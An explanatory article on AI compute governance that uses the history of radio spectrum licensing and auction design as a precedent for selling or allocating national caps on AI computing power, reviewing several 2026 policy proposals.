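# Spectrum auctions as a precedent for auctioning national AI compute allowances

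## What would it mean to auction a national compute allowance?

In a spectrum auction, a government sells the highest-bidding companies the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies. The United States has held such auctions since 1994, and several European governments sold frequencies for third-generation (3G) mobile phones this way in 2000 and 2001. A few writers on AI policy have proposed something similar for computing power. A country would fix the total amount of computing it allows for advanced AI, divide it into permits, and sell them to AI companies.

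No government has auctioned a national compute allowance, so there is no direct evidence on how it would go. Spectrum auctions are an obvious source of indirect evidence, because there too states created a limited number of rights and sold them to large firms that felt they could not do without them. How useful the comparison is depends on how similar the two kinds of rights are.

### Compute, and what a cap could count

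AI researchers use the word "compute" for the processing power that goes into training and running AI models. In training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step as it works through huge amounts of data. Running the finished model for users goes by the name of inference. Both come down to simple arithmetic on a vast scale, so both have a natural unit: the single operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation). The other common unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip working for one hour. Converting between the two takes one line:

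operations = chips × rated operations per second × share of that rate achieved × seconds

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the training of a state-of-the-art model at close to 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If a company gets half of that in practice, the training run takes around 560 million chip-hours, equivalent to 63,000 H100s running for a year or 250,000 for three months.

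Compute is easier to count than the other inputs to an AI model, because anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in seconds, but each new data centre needs its own chips. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026) points out that cloud companies already track and bill customers' usage by the hour. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising ways to check what AI developers are doing, either by controlling where the hardware goes or by changing the design of the chips. A cap could also exempt phones and laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026) gives the price of an H100 AI chip as $40,000 and explains that hundreds of weaker chips wired together are a poor substitute because of delays and memory limits.

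A "cap on compute" can still mean quite different things, depending on what the government counts:

- Chips built. The government limits how many AI chips companies may add in a year. A company needs a permit once, when it builds, and can then run the chip until it wears out. Chips that were already running when the cap began stay outside it.
- Chips held. The government limits the total in operation. A company needs a permit for every working chip, and scrapping an old chip frees a permit for a new one.
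- Operations used in training. A permit works like a fuel coupon: the training run uses it up. This comes closest to what worries people about advanced AI, but it is the hardest to police, because the same chips can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon.

It matters whether a cap covers inference as well as training. Using 2025 figures, Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used around 10²⁷ operations a year to answer users' prompts, about as many as it takes to train a top model. A cap on training alone would have left out all of that inference compute.

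A national allowance also differs from a limit on any single model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban AI systems above a certain size everywhere. Under that kind of rule, one company's training run doesn't reduce how much compute others can use, so companies don't have to compete for shares as they would under a cap on the total.

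### What a spectrum licence is

A radio transmitter sends its signal over a range of frequencies, known as a band, and a receiver tuned to that band picks up every signal on it within reach. If two phone networks use the same band in the same town, their signals interfere and neither works properly. Governments prevent this by forbidding transmission on most bands without a licence. A spectrum licence for mobile service covers a specific band, area and term, which for 3G was typically fifteen or twenty years. Within those limits, the holder usually has exclusive use of the band.

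Only a few such licences can exist in one place. High frequencies fade over short distances and pass poorly through walls. Low frequencies travel well, but the low range is narrow, and the amount of traffic a network can carry grows with the width of its band. Mobile phones therefore work best between a few hundred and a few thousand megahertz (million cycles per second), and broadcasters, armed forces and air traffic controllers already use much of that range. Splitting the rest into dozens of licences would leave no company with enough for a decent service. For its 3G sale in 2000, the British government made five licences from a pair of 60-megahertz blocks, one for signals from phone to mast and one for signals from mast to phone, plus another 20 megahertz of unpaired frequencies.

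The limit on spectrum is somewhat flexible. Different companies can use the same band in distant cities, better equipment can carry more traffic on it, and a government can move existing users elsewhere. But on the day of an auction, the seller knows fairly precisely how much spectrum it has to offer.

A spectrum licence also gives the auction winner only the right to transmit. The winner still has to pay for masts and equipment, and to attract customers. Similarly, a lab that bought a compute permit would still need the chips, the building and the electricity.

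Compute has no equivalent of radio interference, since one lab's data centre does not stop another's from working. Supply is what currently limits the labs, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that the tightest constraint has shifted from electricity to chip production. A national compute allowance would add a limit chosen by a government. The permits would have value only if that limit were lower than what companies could and would otherwise build.

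### Who has proposed selling compute rights

The most developed version is in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in July 2026. The scenario centres on a policy package called Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast of what governments will do. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a long 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, gives the co-authors' own odds of something like Plan A happening as 5–20%.

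In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. Other countries join them. AI keeps improving, more slowly and under inspection, and by the early 2030s AI systems and robots are expanding the economy so fast that governments decide to slow its growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote the scenario's description of this policy. The countries cap their total production of robots and compute, and companies need permits to build either. The permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded".

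*Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review on the forum LessWrong, quotes some of the numbers. Production may grow fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap stands at 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips, and a robot permit costs on the order of $200,000. If every robot under the cap needed a permit at that price, the permits would cost $16 trillion in total. Most of the fees go back to the public. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 for each American adult in 2032, or roughly $12 trillion, so the figures are broadly consistent. However, they assume an economy that grows by more than 80% a year, which the reviewer finds high, and they don't indicate what today's labs would pay for a permit.

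The quoted passage does not name a seller for the permits, but it is almost certainly each state and not an international body. Growiec and colleagues call the permits state-issued, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Kokotajlo describes the permit revenue as income for the government. According to the accompanying summary, Plan A creates no single global regulator, and each country regulates its own companies while the others can check. Countries would therefore first have to agree on the size of each national cap, and each would then sell permits under its own. Spectrum auctions are a precedent only for the selling. The reviewer expects the bargaining over robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal, since a limit per head of population would cut into China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on what each country already has.

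Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cap-and-trade scheme is not one of Plan A's core principles. The scheme slows growth and raises money, while other rules, above all a ban on letting AI speed up its own development without restraint, address the danger from the most advanced models. Consistent with this, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post with suggestions for further research, calls cap and trade on compute a key part of the plan's industrial policy. The post also raises the possibility of a different Plan A that would hold back AI capabilities mainly by limiting compute, and suggests that this would be easier to enforce. The permits in that version would determine which labs could train the most powerful models, so auctioning them would resemble a 3G sale much more than the auction in the published scenario does.

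Growiec and fellow economists treat the permit sale as a tax on capital, with the proceeds paid out as a basic income. They see one practical advantage over an ordinary tax. The company pays before it builds, which makes evasion harder. A small group still owns the chips and robots under this scheme.

Christoph's proposal, published by the World Economic Forum, directly targets training. A regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes, using the amount of compute and other signs of capability, and would cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits, counted in units of compute, and could trade them. Unusually, the number of permits required would also depend on a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with good ones would need fewer permits for the same run. With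 made-up numbers, a run of 10²⁷ operations might require permits for 0.8 × 10²⁷ from a careful lab and 1.5 × 10²⁷ from a careless one. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and revenue from auctioning the permits would pay for audits, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them.

With the multiplier, the cap would no longer fix the physical amount of computing. If every lab earned a multiplier of 0.5, a country could do twice as much training under the same cap. That may be acceptable, since Christoph's aim is to reward safety, but the evaluators' scores would be worth a lot of money, and labs would presumably fight over them. Christoph concedes that it would also be hard to decide which runs are high-stakes, stop developers from splitting a big run into small ones that escape the rule, and keep the monitoring from turning into government surveillance.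 The article leaves open whether the regulator would be national or international, and it does not include a design for the auction.

The two proposals would sell different kinds of permit. A company would buy a Plan A permit in advance, like a spectrum licence, and then earn money from it for years. Christoph's permits cover a set period, so a lab would have to keep buying new ones. A company that overpaid for a Plan A permit would be stuck with the mistake for much longer.

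Some related ideas involve no sale of rights. According to Paper Notes' *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a summary of Bornstein and Bedi's paper, the two want a cap-and-trade system that would make AI companies more efficient and less polluting, but the government would give out the allowances free. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out what the group would have Washington do first. Its rules are proportions, such as a requirement that a company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes auctions of data-centre time, which would be ordinary commerce between owners and users of chips, with no cap and no need for the state's permission.

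### The position in December 2026

No country caps the total compute that its AI companies may build, hold or use. Some legislators have adopted a threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the first to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also has one. A developer that crosses a threshold has to do more testing and reporting, but it and its rivals can train as many models above the threshold as they like.

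The closest current proposals would limit AI capabilities rather than compute. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements.

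A limit on capability would not give a government anything to auction, because one lab reaching the limit uses up nothing that another lab needs. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called compute caps the best way to pace AI development and perplexity a bad one. But to auction compute, a government would first have to decide to cap the total and then decide to sell it, and no government has yet made either decision.

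The history of spectrum is no help with the first of those, or with how large the cap should be. It is much more useful on what follows once a government has a fixed quantity of something and a handful of rival firms that badly want it:

- Would the price reflect what compute is worth to the labs, or mainly the rules of the sale and how many bidders turned up?
- Would the winners pay too much, and if they did, would they cut back on other spending or pass the cost on to their customers?
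- What could the government do about a lab that won permits and then ran out of money?
- Could a young company that lives on investors' money win anything against Google, and would the largest bidders buy permits partly to keep them away from everyone else?

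## Why sell scarce rights instead of giving them away?

For most of the twentieth century, the United States gave radio licences away. It tried two ways of choosing who got them, and both worked badly enough that Congress eventually agreed to sell them. A government dividing up a compute allowance would have the same options, and writers on AI have proposed a few more.

### Hearings, then lotteries

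From 1927, officials chose between rival applicants for a frequency at a comparative hearing. Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum* describes how each applicant set out its advantages, members of the public could comment, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) weighed which applicant was readiest and best able to serve the public. The winner paid nothing but accepted a duty to operate in the public interest.

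That standard was vague enough to leave room for favours. Noam (1998), in *Spectrum Auctions*, reports that after the 1952 presidential election, newspapers that had endorsed Eisenhower had a chance at a television licence, while those that had backed Stevenson did not. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, cites research finding that stations given free licences mostly failed to deliver the public services that were supposed to justify the system. He also quotes an estimate that about 80% of the profits of VHF television stations came from simply holding a scarce licence.

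In the early 1980s, the FCC had two mobile phone licences to award in each of 734 local markets. This was more than its hearings could handle, so it asked Congress for a faster method. Congress refused to allow auctions but authorised lotteries. After holding hearings for the first 30 markets, the FCC awarded the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989. Applicants had to show that they could build and run a phone network, but so-called application mills produced the necessary engineering plans and financial papers in bulk. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, around 280 for each licence. Hazlett estimates that between $500 million and $1 billion was wasted on them, and thinks the Treasury gave up several times that sum.

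Paul Milgrom, an economist who helped design the spectrum auctions, recalls in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) that a dentist or a flight attendant could enter the earlier licence lotteries on the same terms as a phone company. The phone companies then bought the licences from the winners, so they were already paying for spectrum, but the government didn't receive the money.

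Congress changed its mind in 1993 and let the FCC auction new licences for services with paying subscribers. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist who led the work on auctions, says in the same conversation that this happened because the lotteries were breaking down and the new Clinton administration needed money, since a 1990 budget law required new spending to come with new revenue. The act excluded radio and television stations. It also excluded renewals, so nobody had to bid for a licence they already held. The first auction opened on 25 July 1994 and sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. The Congressional Budget Office later projected $27 billion from all the sales the act had authorised, far more than it or almost anyone else had predicted when the law passed.

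According to Milgrom, the American phone companies put up little resistance because they had been buying spectrum from lottery winners and preferred an orderly sale. In Europe, a few established operators expected to receive new spectrum anyway and preferred to get it free. Today's AI labs are much more like the European operators, because an auction would charge them for running chips, which they now do without a permit. A government that wanted their support might be tempted to copy the American exemption for existing holders and sell permits only for new chips.

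### Coase's argument, and the objections

The case for selling was more than forty years old by then. Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctioning frequencies in 1951, and the economist Ronald Coase worked out the argument in 1959. The standard defence of hearings was that only so many stations can operate without interfering with each other, so the government has to decide who may broadcast. The Supreme Court had endorsed this reasoning in 1943.

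*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) sets out Coase's reply. A limit on the number of stations just means that frequencies are scarce, and prices already allocate other scarce resources such as land and labour. Someone has to define what each licence permits, or signals will interfere with each other, but a government that has defined the rights can sell them as easily as it can award them. Coase noticed that stations were already changing hands along with their licences. He would also have let owners rearrange their rights after the sale, for instance by accepting some interference from a neighbour who paid for it. Coase thought regulators were wrong to aim for minimal interference and that the aim "should be to maximize output."

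The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes a passage listing some possible users of a single frequency, including the police, a taxi service, an oil company and a film studio. Coase thought prices would be especially useful when users differ this much. This part of the argument carries over well to compute, because an official would find it very hard to say whether a thousand chips would do more good if used to design drugs, write software or train the next model.

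Experts were scornful. Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, had already dismissed Herzel's idea as the kind with which it is "merely the fashion of economists to amuse themselves". A more serious objection was that regulators would lose their hold over broadcasters if the government sold licences instead of giving them away. Hazlett answers that regulators can make any obligation they want a condition of the licences they sell. He suspects that politicians liked the old system because they could influence programmes without written rules, since broadcasters' licences depended on official goodwill. According to Kwerel, legislators at the 1986 congressional hearings on auctions also worried that phone companies would raise prices to recover their bids, and that a few rich firms would buy up the spectrum and leave it unused.

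Eli Noam of Columbia University made the best-known case against auctions after they had won. He accepted that they beat hearings and lotteries, and supported them for the time being, but he had three main complaints:

- Auctions become a way to raise money. Congress adopted them to shrink the deficit, and a government that gets used to the income has a reason to keep spectrum scarce, since releasing more of it lowers the price. Noam called the result a tax on communications, based on artificial scarcity.
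- Payment in advance keeps out new firms with unproven technology, because investors don't fund every good idea.
- The highest bid may come from whoever expects to face the least competition. In the extreme case, a bidder would pay up to the full value of a monopoly.

The first complaint is more worrying for compute than it was for spectrum. A finance ministry earns the most from permits at the cap that maximises price times quantity. There is no reason for this to be the cap that best controls the risks from AI, and it could be much looser. Paying the proceeds to citizens, as Plan A would, doesn't remove the problem, because voters would then have a stake in the revenue too.

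Noam proposed charging users a small fee for each transmission instead of selling exclusive frequencies. The fee would rise when the band was busy and fall to zero when it was empty. The technology for this did not exist in 1998. One-month compute permits would come fairly close to his proposal, and a new lab could start small without first raising the money for a twenty-year licence.

### Beauty contests for 3G

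Several European governments continued to award 3G licences by comparing applicants' plans, even after Britain and Germany had decided to auction theirs. Economists call this a beauty contest. It is much like a comparative hearing, though governments sometimes charged the winners a fixed price.

Spain held its contest in March 2000. Officials compared applicants' commitments on matters such as investment and coverage, and awarded four licences at about €130 million each. Britain's auction ended the following month at far higher prices, and critics accused the Spanish government of having given the licences away. In response, the government sharply raised the annual spectrum charge, but later reduced it. One of the four winners, a newcomer called Xfera, did not open for business until the end of 2006.

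Sweden charged almost nothing for its 3G licences and awarded them mainly on promised coverage. Applicants first had to show that their plans were financially and technically sound. The regulator then ranked those that passed by how much of the country they promised to reach and how soon, which encouraged large promises. The four winners promised to cover nearly the whole population of a large, sparsely populated country by the end of 2003, and none of them did so on time. Orange gave up without launching a service. The best-known loser was Telia, the former state monopoly and the country's largest mobile operator, whose plan failed the technical test. Telia soon entered the 3G market by forming a joint network company with Tele2, one of the winners.

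France combined a contest with a very high price. In 2000, guided by the British and German results, the government offered four licences at €4.95 billion each. Only two companies, France Télécom and SFR, applied by the deadline in January 2001. That October the government cut the fee to an eighth of the original, €619 million, plus 1% of the licensee's 3G revenue, and lengthened the licences from fifteen to twenty years. Bouygues Telecom took a third licence on the new terms in 2002. The fourth had no lasting holder until Free Mobile won it at the end of 2009, for €240 million.

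The French government had to guess what a licence was worth, and it guessed at the top of a boom. An auctioneer can misjudge the value and still sell every licence if the reserve price is low enough. The French price cut also set an awkward precedent, because a company that expects a government to relent can safely agree to almost any price. The problem with the Swedish contest was that promises were easy to make. If a government gave compute permits to the labs with the best safety plans, it would have to check later whether the labs had followed those plans, and be willing to take permits away from a national champion that had not.

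### What a winning bid measures

Speed is the easiest advantage of auctions to document. According to the FCC, comparative hearings took an average of 720 days, lotteries 412 and auctions 233. These figures come from the agency that ran the auctions, and the licences differed, but the gap is large. Auctions are also more transparent, since everyone can see why the winner won. And they raise money for the government that would go to private firms under lotteries or hearings.

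Economists care most about the claim that auctions give rights to whoever values them most. Resale weakens this as an argument against lotteries, because the phone companies eventually bought their licences from the lottery winners. But the lotteries caused delays, created a great deal of paperwork, and lost the country revenue.

A bigger difficulty is that a bid reflects the profit a company expects and the money it can raise, which may differ a lot from what society gains. Some of the profit may come from weak competition or from keeping a rival out. A well-funded company can outbid a poorer one that would put the permit to better use. Bids also leave out harm to other people. Milgrom, a leading promoter of auctions, says that textbook price theory starts from a fixed list of goods and assumes away such side effects, and that markets with large side effects need more planning around them.

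The main side effect of mobile phones was interference, and the licence conditions dealt with most of it in advance. Harm to outsiders is a main reason for wanting a cap on advanced AI. Suppose Lab A expects to make $10 billion from a training run that imposes $6 billion of expected harm on everyone else. Lab B would make $8 billion from a run of the same size and impose $1 billion of harm. Lab A would outbid Lab B in a plain auction, although the country would gain $7 billion from Lab B's run and only $4 billion from Lab A's.

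Christoph's risk multiplier would change the result. If Lab A needed 1.5 permits for the run and Lab B only 0.8, Lab A could pay at most $6.7 billion per permit and Lab B could pay $10 billion. But this works only if the evaluators can tell which lab is riskier, and the FCC was supposed to make roughly that kind of judgement at a comparative hearing. The auction works well for comparing profits, but the evaluators would still have to make the hard judgement about harm.

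This is still a weak argument for giving permits away. The hearings were meant to serve the public interest directly but mostly benefited the broadcasters. A government that can judge safety well enough to run a good beauty contest could use the same judgement to decide who may bid in an auction.

### Who keeps the scarcity rent?

A binding cap makes a chip worth more to a lab than it costs to buy and run. The difference is the scarcity rent, and it exists whether or not the government sells anything. As a hypothetical example, if the cap allows 2 million chips and labs would pay $10,000 above cost for the right to run one more, the rent is $20 billion. In a competitive auction, most of it goes to the treasury. If the government instead gives tradable permits to two labs in proportion to past use, and one ran three times as many chips as the other, the larger lab receives permits worth $15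 billion and the smaller one receives permits worth $5 billion. A new lab receives nothing and has to buy permits from its rivals.

Free permits wouldn't make AI cheaper for customers. A lab that uses a free permit gives up the $10,000 it could have sold the permit for, so it has the same reason to charge a high price as a lab that bought its permit.

Bornstein and Bedi want free allowances because they fear that labs would move abroad to avoid paying. They reject equal shares, which would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to cut people off, and they prefer an efficiency benchmark to plain grandfathering. Their allowances are amounts of electrical power, and they cover only inference, since the two think that a cap on all AI computing would damage research. Company i receives

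Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

where Oᵢ is the number of operations the company runs, B is the power that a reasonably efficient company needs per operation, and Cᵢ is an "assistance factor" that the regulator sets, normally 1. If a company needs only 80% of the benchmark power, it can run 25% more operations on its allowances, or sell a fifth of them. It can also save unused allowances for later years.

This formula does not really cap compute. Total allowances grow with total operations, so if every company doubles its output, the regulator hands out twice as much unless it halves the benchmark. The paper includes a proof that companies would use fewer operations under the scheme. In the model behind it, a company balances better performance against a running cost of a per operation and an allowance price of b, and it chooses

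x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly performance improves with compute. Without the scheme, b disappears and x is larger. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as running the operation, usage falls by 29%.

However, the proof assumes each company's allowances are fixed, whereas under the formula they depend on Oᵢ. A lab that runs more operations this year would receive more free allowances once the regulator updates its figures. For a lab exactly at the benchmark, those extra allowances are worth as much as the ones it used up, apart from the delay, so it has almost no incentive to run fewer operations. It still has an incentive to use less power per operation. That may satisfy Bornstein and Bedi, who are concerned with emissions and access for smaller companies, but a government trying to limit the amount of AI would need a different rule.

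The labs would keep the rent, and they would fight over all three terms in the formula: which operations count, how strict the benchmark is, and who deserves assistance. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that the assistance factor could be above 1 for companies with clean energy and below 1 for those guilty of monopolistic behaviour. Each such adjustment would require the regulator to judge companies on merit, as in a small beauty contest. If labs expect plain grandfathering, they will run as many chips as they can during the years that will set their shares.

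### A ceiling on each lab's own compute

Other proposals avoid permits. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of compute that each lab may spend on making AI more capable. Labs would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a lab cuts capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. The share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and most of the rest goes to safety research and screening for misuse. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

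A ceiling of this kind gives every lab a research allowance in proportion to the number of chips it has, and no lab can sell any of its allowance. Under a 20% ceiling, a lab that wants one more chip for research has to get five and use the other four for something else. A lab with five times as many chips as its rival keeps five times the research compute, however good the rival's ideas are. The ceiling also doesn't set a national total for research compute. If the lab in the example had 3.3 times as many chips, it could do as much capabilities research as before.

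The rent is harder to trace here. The state collects none of it. Customers probably get some, because 2.7 times as much compute would serve them and its price should fall, although they would wait longer for better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) counts that delay as a disadvantage of taking compute from capability research. The labs keep the rest, including whatever they save by no longer having to match each other's research spending.

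The lobbying would concentrate on definitions. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit there are many edge cases. They list misclassified research and work done on outside computers among the likely ways to cheat, and think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Labs would also disagree about whether to have a ceiling at all. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg has talked of moving more of Meta's compute from research to inference, and that cynics see this as the choice of a company better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs. A research-heavy start-up with few customers would have the opposite interest.

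An equal percentage does have one political advantage over free allowances and risk scores. As AI Futures Project argues, a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. The state could also take part of the rent through a tax instead of an auction. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax below it. The government would then have to set the tax rates itself, with the same risk of guessing badly that France took with its licence fee.

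An auction would not end lobbying. Milgrom recalls that in some countries with four phone companies, the rules barred each from buying more than a quarter of the spectrum, which left them nothing to compete for and kept the price down. Labs that failed to get free permits would probably ask for similar limits.

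## How do spectrum auctions work, and which format suits compute?

The FCC had never run an auction before 1994. Familiar auctions sell one item at a time, which doesn't suit spectrum licences well because the value of each licence depends on which others a company wins. A company with a licence for Boston would usually pay extra for New York, so that its customers could use their phones in both cities. It would pay much less for a second Boston licence that did the same job as the first.

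Simpler methods have produced embarrassing results. In 1990, New Zealand took sealed bids on several licences at once and charged each winner the second-highest bid. *Spectrum Auction Design* (Brero, 2025) mentions a company that bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000, and a student who bid NZ$1 for a small-city television licence and got it free because nobody else bid. In 2000, in a sale separate from its 3G auction, Switzerland sold three licences one after another. The first two were similar and fetched 121 million and 134 million francs. The third was more valuable but fetched only 55 million.

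### The simultaneous ascending auction

The FCC built its format from two proposals, one by Milgrom and Robert Wilson and the other by Preston McAfee, another economist. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) describes the result, the simultaneous ascending auction, in its explanation of why Milgrom and Wilson won that year's Nobel prize in economics. It works roughly like this:

1. Every licence is on sale at the same time, starting from a low price. In each round, companies submit bids on whichever licences they want.
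2. After the round, the auctioneer publishes the standing high bid on each licence. Whoever made that bid will win the licence unless someone beats it.
3. A new bid has to exceed the standing high bid by a minimum increment. If the increment is 10% and the standing high bid is $50 million, the next bid must be at least $55 million.
4. A company has to keep bidding in order to keep its right to bid. This is the activity rule.
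5. Bidding stays open on every licence until a whole round passes without a new bid on any of them. The standing high bidders then win, and pay what they bid.

The activity rule exists because every company would rather wait to see its rivals' bids, which reveal what they think the licences are worth. If everyone held back, the auction would hardly move. Suppose a company enters with the right to bid on six licences. If in some round it has the standing high bid on two and makes new bids on two more, it can bid on at most four from then on. Regulators often relax the rule in the early rounds, but a company that sits out most of the auction can't start bidding at the end.

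The closing rule lets a company that loses its lead on one licence switch to a cheaper one that would serve it nearly as well, which keeps the prices of similar licences close. Ausubel and Cramton (1998), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, report that in the FCC's first sale, similar licences sold on average within 0.3% of the mean price for their category. The five most desirable went to three companies for exactly $80 million each. Because a company can see whether its rivals are much less keen, open bidding also reduces the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder to be the one who most overestimated the value.

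The FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions* gives the results of the first three sales in this format:

| Licences sold | Dates | Number | Rounds | Net winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide paging and messaging | 25–29 July 1994 | 10 | 47 | $617 million |
| Regional paging and messaging | 26 October – 8 November 1994 | 30 | 105 | $393 million |
| Mobile phone service | 5 December 1994 – 13 March 1995 | 99 | 112 | $7,019 million |

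Together they raised $8 billion. Competition was fairly strong, at least at first. The FCC's *Auction 1* summary lists 29 qualified bidders for the ten nationwide licences, six of whom won at least one.

The third sale took more than three months. That is tolerable for licences that companies will hold for years, but if a government began selling one-month compute permits this way at the start of the month, the permits would expire before the sale ended.

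### Winning only part of a set

A simultaneous ascending auction takes a separate bid on each licence, which is a problem for a company that needs several licences together. In a simple example from Brero's slides, two licences are for sale. A regional company wants either one and would pay 8. A national company would pay 10 for the pair but has no use for just one.

When the price of each licence reaches 5, the pair costs 10, so the national company stops bidding. But if it already has the standing high bid on one licence, it has to pay 5 for something it can't use. The regional company gets the other licence for slightly over 5. Economists call this the exposure problem. It also wastes value, because the pair was worth 10 to the national company and the regional company's single licence is worth only 8. A national company that expected this might not bid at all.

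The obvious fix is to allow package bids, which are all-or-nothing offers for a set of licences. The national company bids 10 for the pair, the regional company bids 8 for one licence, and the national company wins. If the winner pays only enough to beat the other bids, it pays 8.

However, second-price rules for packages have a loophole, as another example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows. One company would pay 2 for a pair of licences and nothing for either alone. Its rival would pay only 1 for the pair, so it should lose. Instead, the rival registers a second company under another name, and each of the two bids 2 for a different licence. Their bids total 4, so they win. The rival gets both licences free, because if either of its bids were removed, the highest total from the remaining bids would still be only 2.

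The best-known package format is the combinatorial clock auction, which Milgrom developed with Lawrence Ausubel and Peter Cramton. In the first stage, called the clock stage, the auctioneer announces a price for each licence, and each company names the one package it would buy at those prices. Prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply, until it no longer does. Companies then submit sealed bids, which can improve their earlier offers or add other packages, within limits that depend on how they bid in the clock stage. Finally, a computer finds the combination of bids with the highest total value and calculates a second-price payment for each winner. The payment rule closes the loophole by requiring winners to pay at least as much as any group of losers offered for the same licences. In the example, the rival and its shell company would owe 2 for licences worth 1 to them.

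Britain sold its 4G spectrum this way in 2013, according to Geoffrey Myers's book *Spectrum Auctions* (2023). The format removes the exposure problem and most of the reasons for strategic bidding, but the Academy notes that small bidders tend to do disproportionately badly and may stay away. A company's bids can also change what a rival pays without affecting the company's own result, so some companies leave out honest bids that would only help others, and some bid purely to make a rival pay more. Bidding is also a lot of work, because ten licences can make 1,023 different packages, and a company can't seriously value them all.

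Whether compute permits need package bids depends mostly on how the government divides them up. Suppose a training run takes three months and the government sells each month's permits separately. A lab could win enough permits for January and February but not for March, leaving it with a partly trained model. Package bids across months would prevent this, but selling permits that last three months or longer would be much simpler and would prevent most such cases.

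### A sealed bid at the end

Ascending auctions have two other weaknesses that package bids don't fix. Klemperer (2002) notes that companies can use the early rounds, when prices are low, to signal who should win what, and then stop pushing up the price, as happened in Germany in 1999. Weaker companies may also decide not to enter, because a stronger rival can see every bid and beat it.

Paul Klemperer, an Oxford economist who advised the British government on its 3G auction, proposed an "Anglo-Dutch" design to deal with both. It starts as an ascending, or English, auction. The open bidding stops when the remaining bidders outnumber the licences by one. Each remaining company then makes one sealed bid, which can't be below the current price, and the highest bids win. This last stage resembles a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody claims the item, because a company must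 choose its price without knowing what its rivals would pay.

If a licence is worth 100 to an established operator and 80 to a newcomer, the established operator can always outbid the newcomer in an ascending auction, so the newcomer has little reason to spend money on preparing a bid. If it stays out, the licence sells for very little. With a sealed last round, the established operator has to guess the newcomer's bid. It could bid 80 and be nearly sure of winning, or bid 60 and keep more profit if it wins. If it bids 60, the newcomer can win with 65. This possibility makes it worthwhile for the newcomer to enter, which pushes the established operator to bid more.

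The drawback is that the licence can go to the company that values it less, as it does when the newcomer wins with 65. The sealed round also hides rivals' bids just when the bidding is most serious, so a company that has overestimated the licence's value has no last chance to correct its estimate by watching them.

The design could be adapted for compute permits. The open bidding might stop once labs were asking for, say, 20% more permits than were available, and each lab would then submit sealed bids for the amount it wanted. This would be most attractive if one or two labs were so far ahead that others doubted it was worth taking part.

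### Selling identical permits by the clock

Most of the rules in these formats exist because spectrum licences differ from one another, but compute permits could all be identical. If each permit covers a fixed number of operations, or the equivalent of one H100 chip, a lab cares only how many permits it gets. A lab with more powerful chips needs more permits per chip.

A clock auction is the natural way to sell many identical units. The auctioneer announces a price per permit, and each lab states how many it would buy at that price. If the total exceeds the supply, the auctioneer raises the price and the labs bid again. An activity rule prevents any lab from asking for more permits as the price rises. The auction ends when the total no longer exceeds the supply, and every winner pays the same price per permit.

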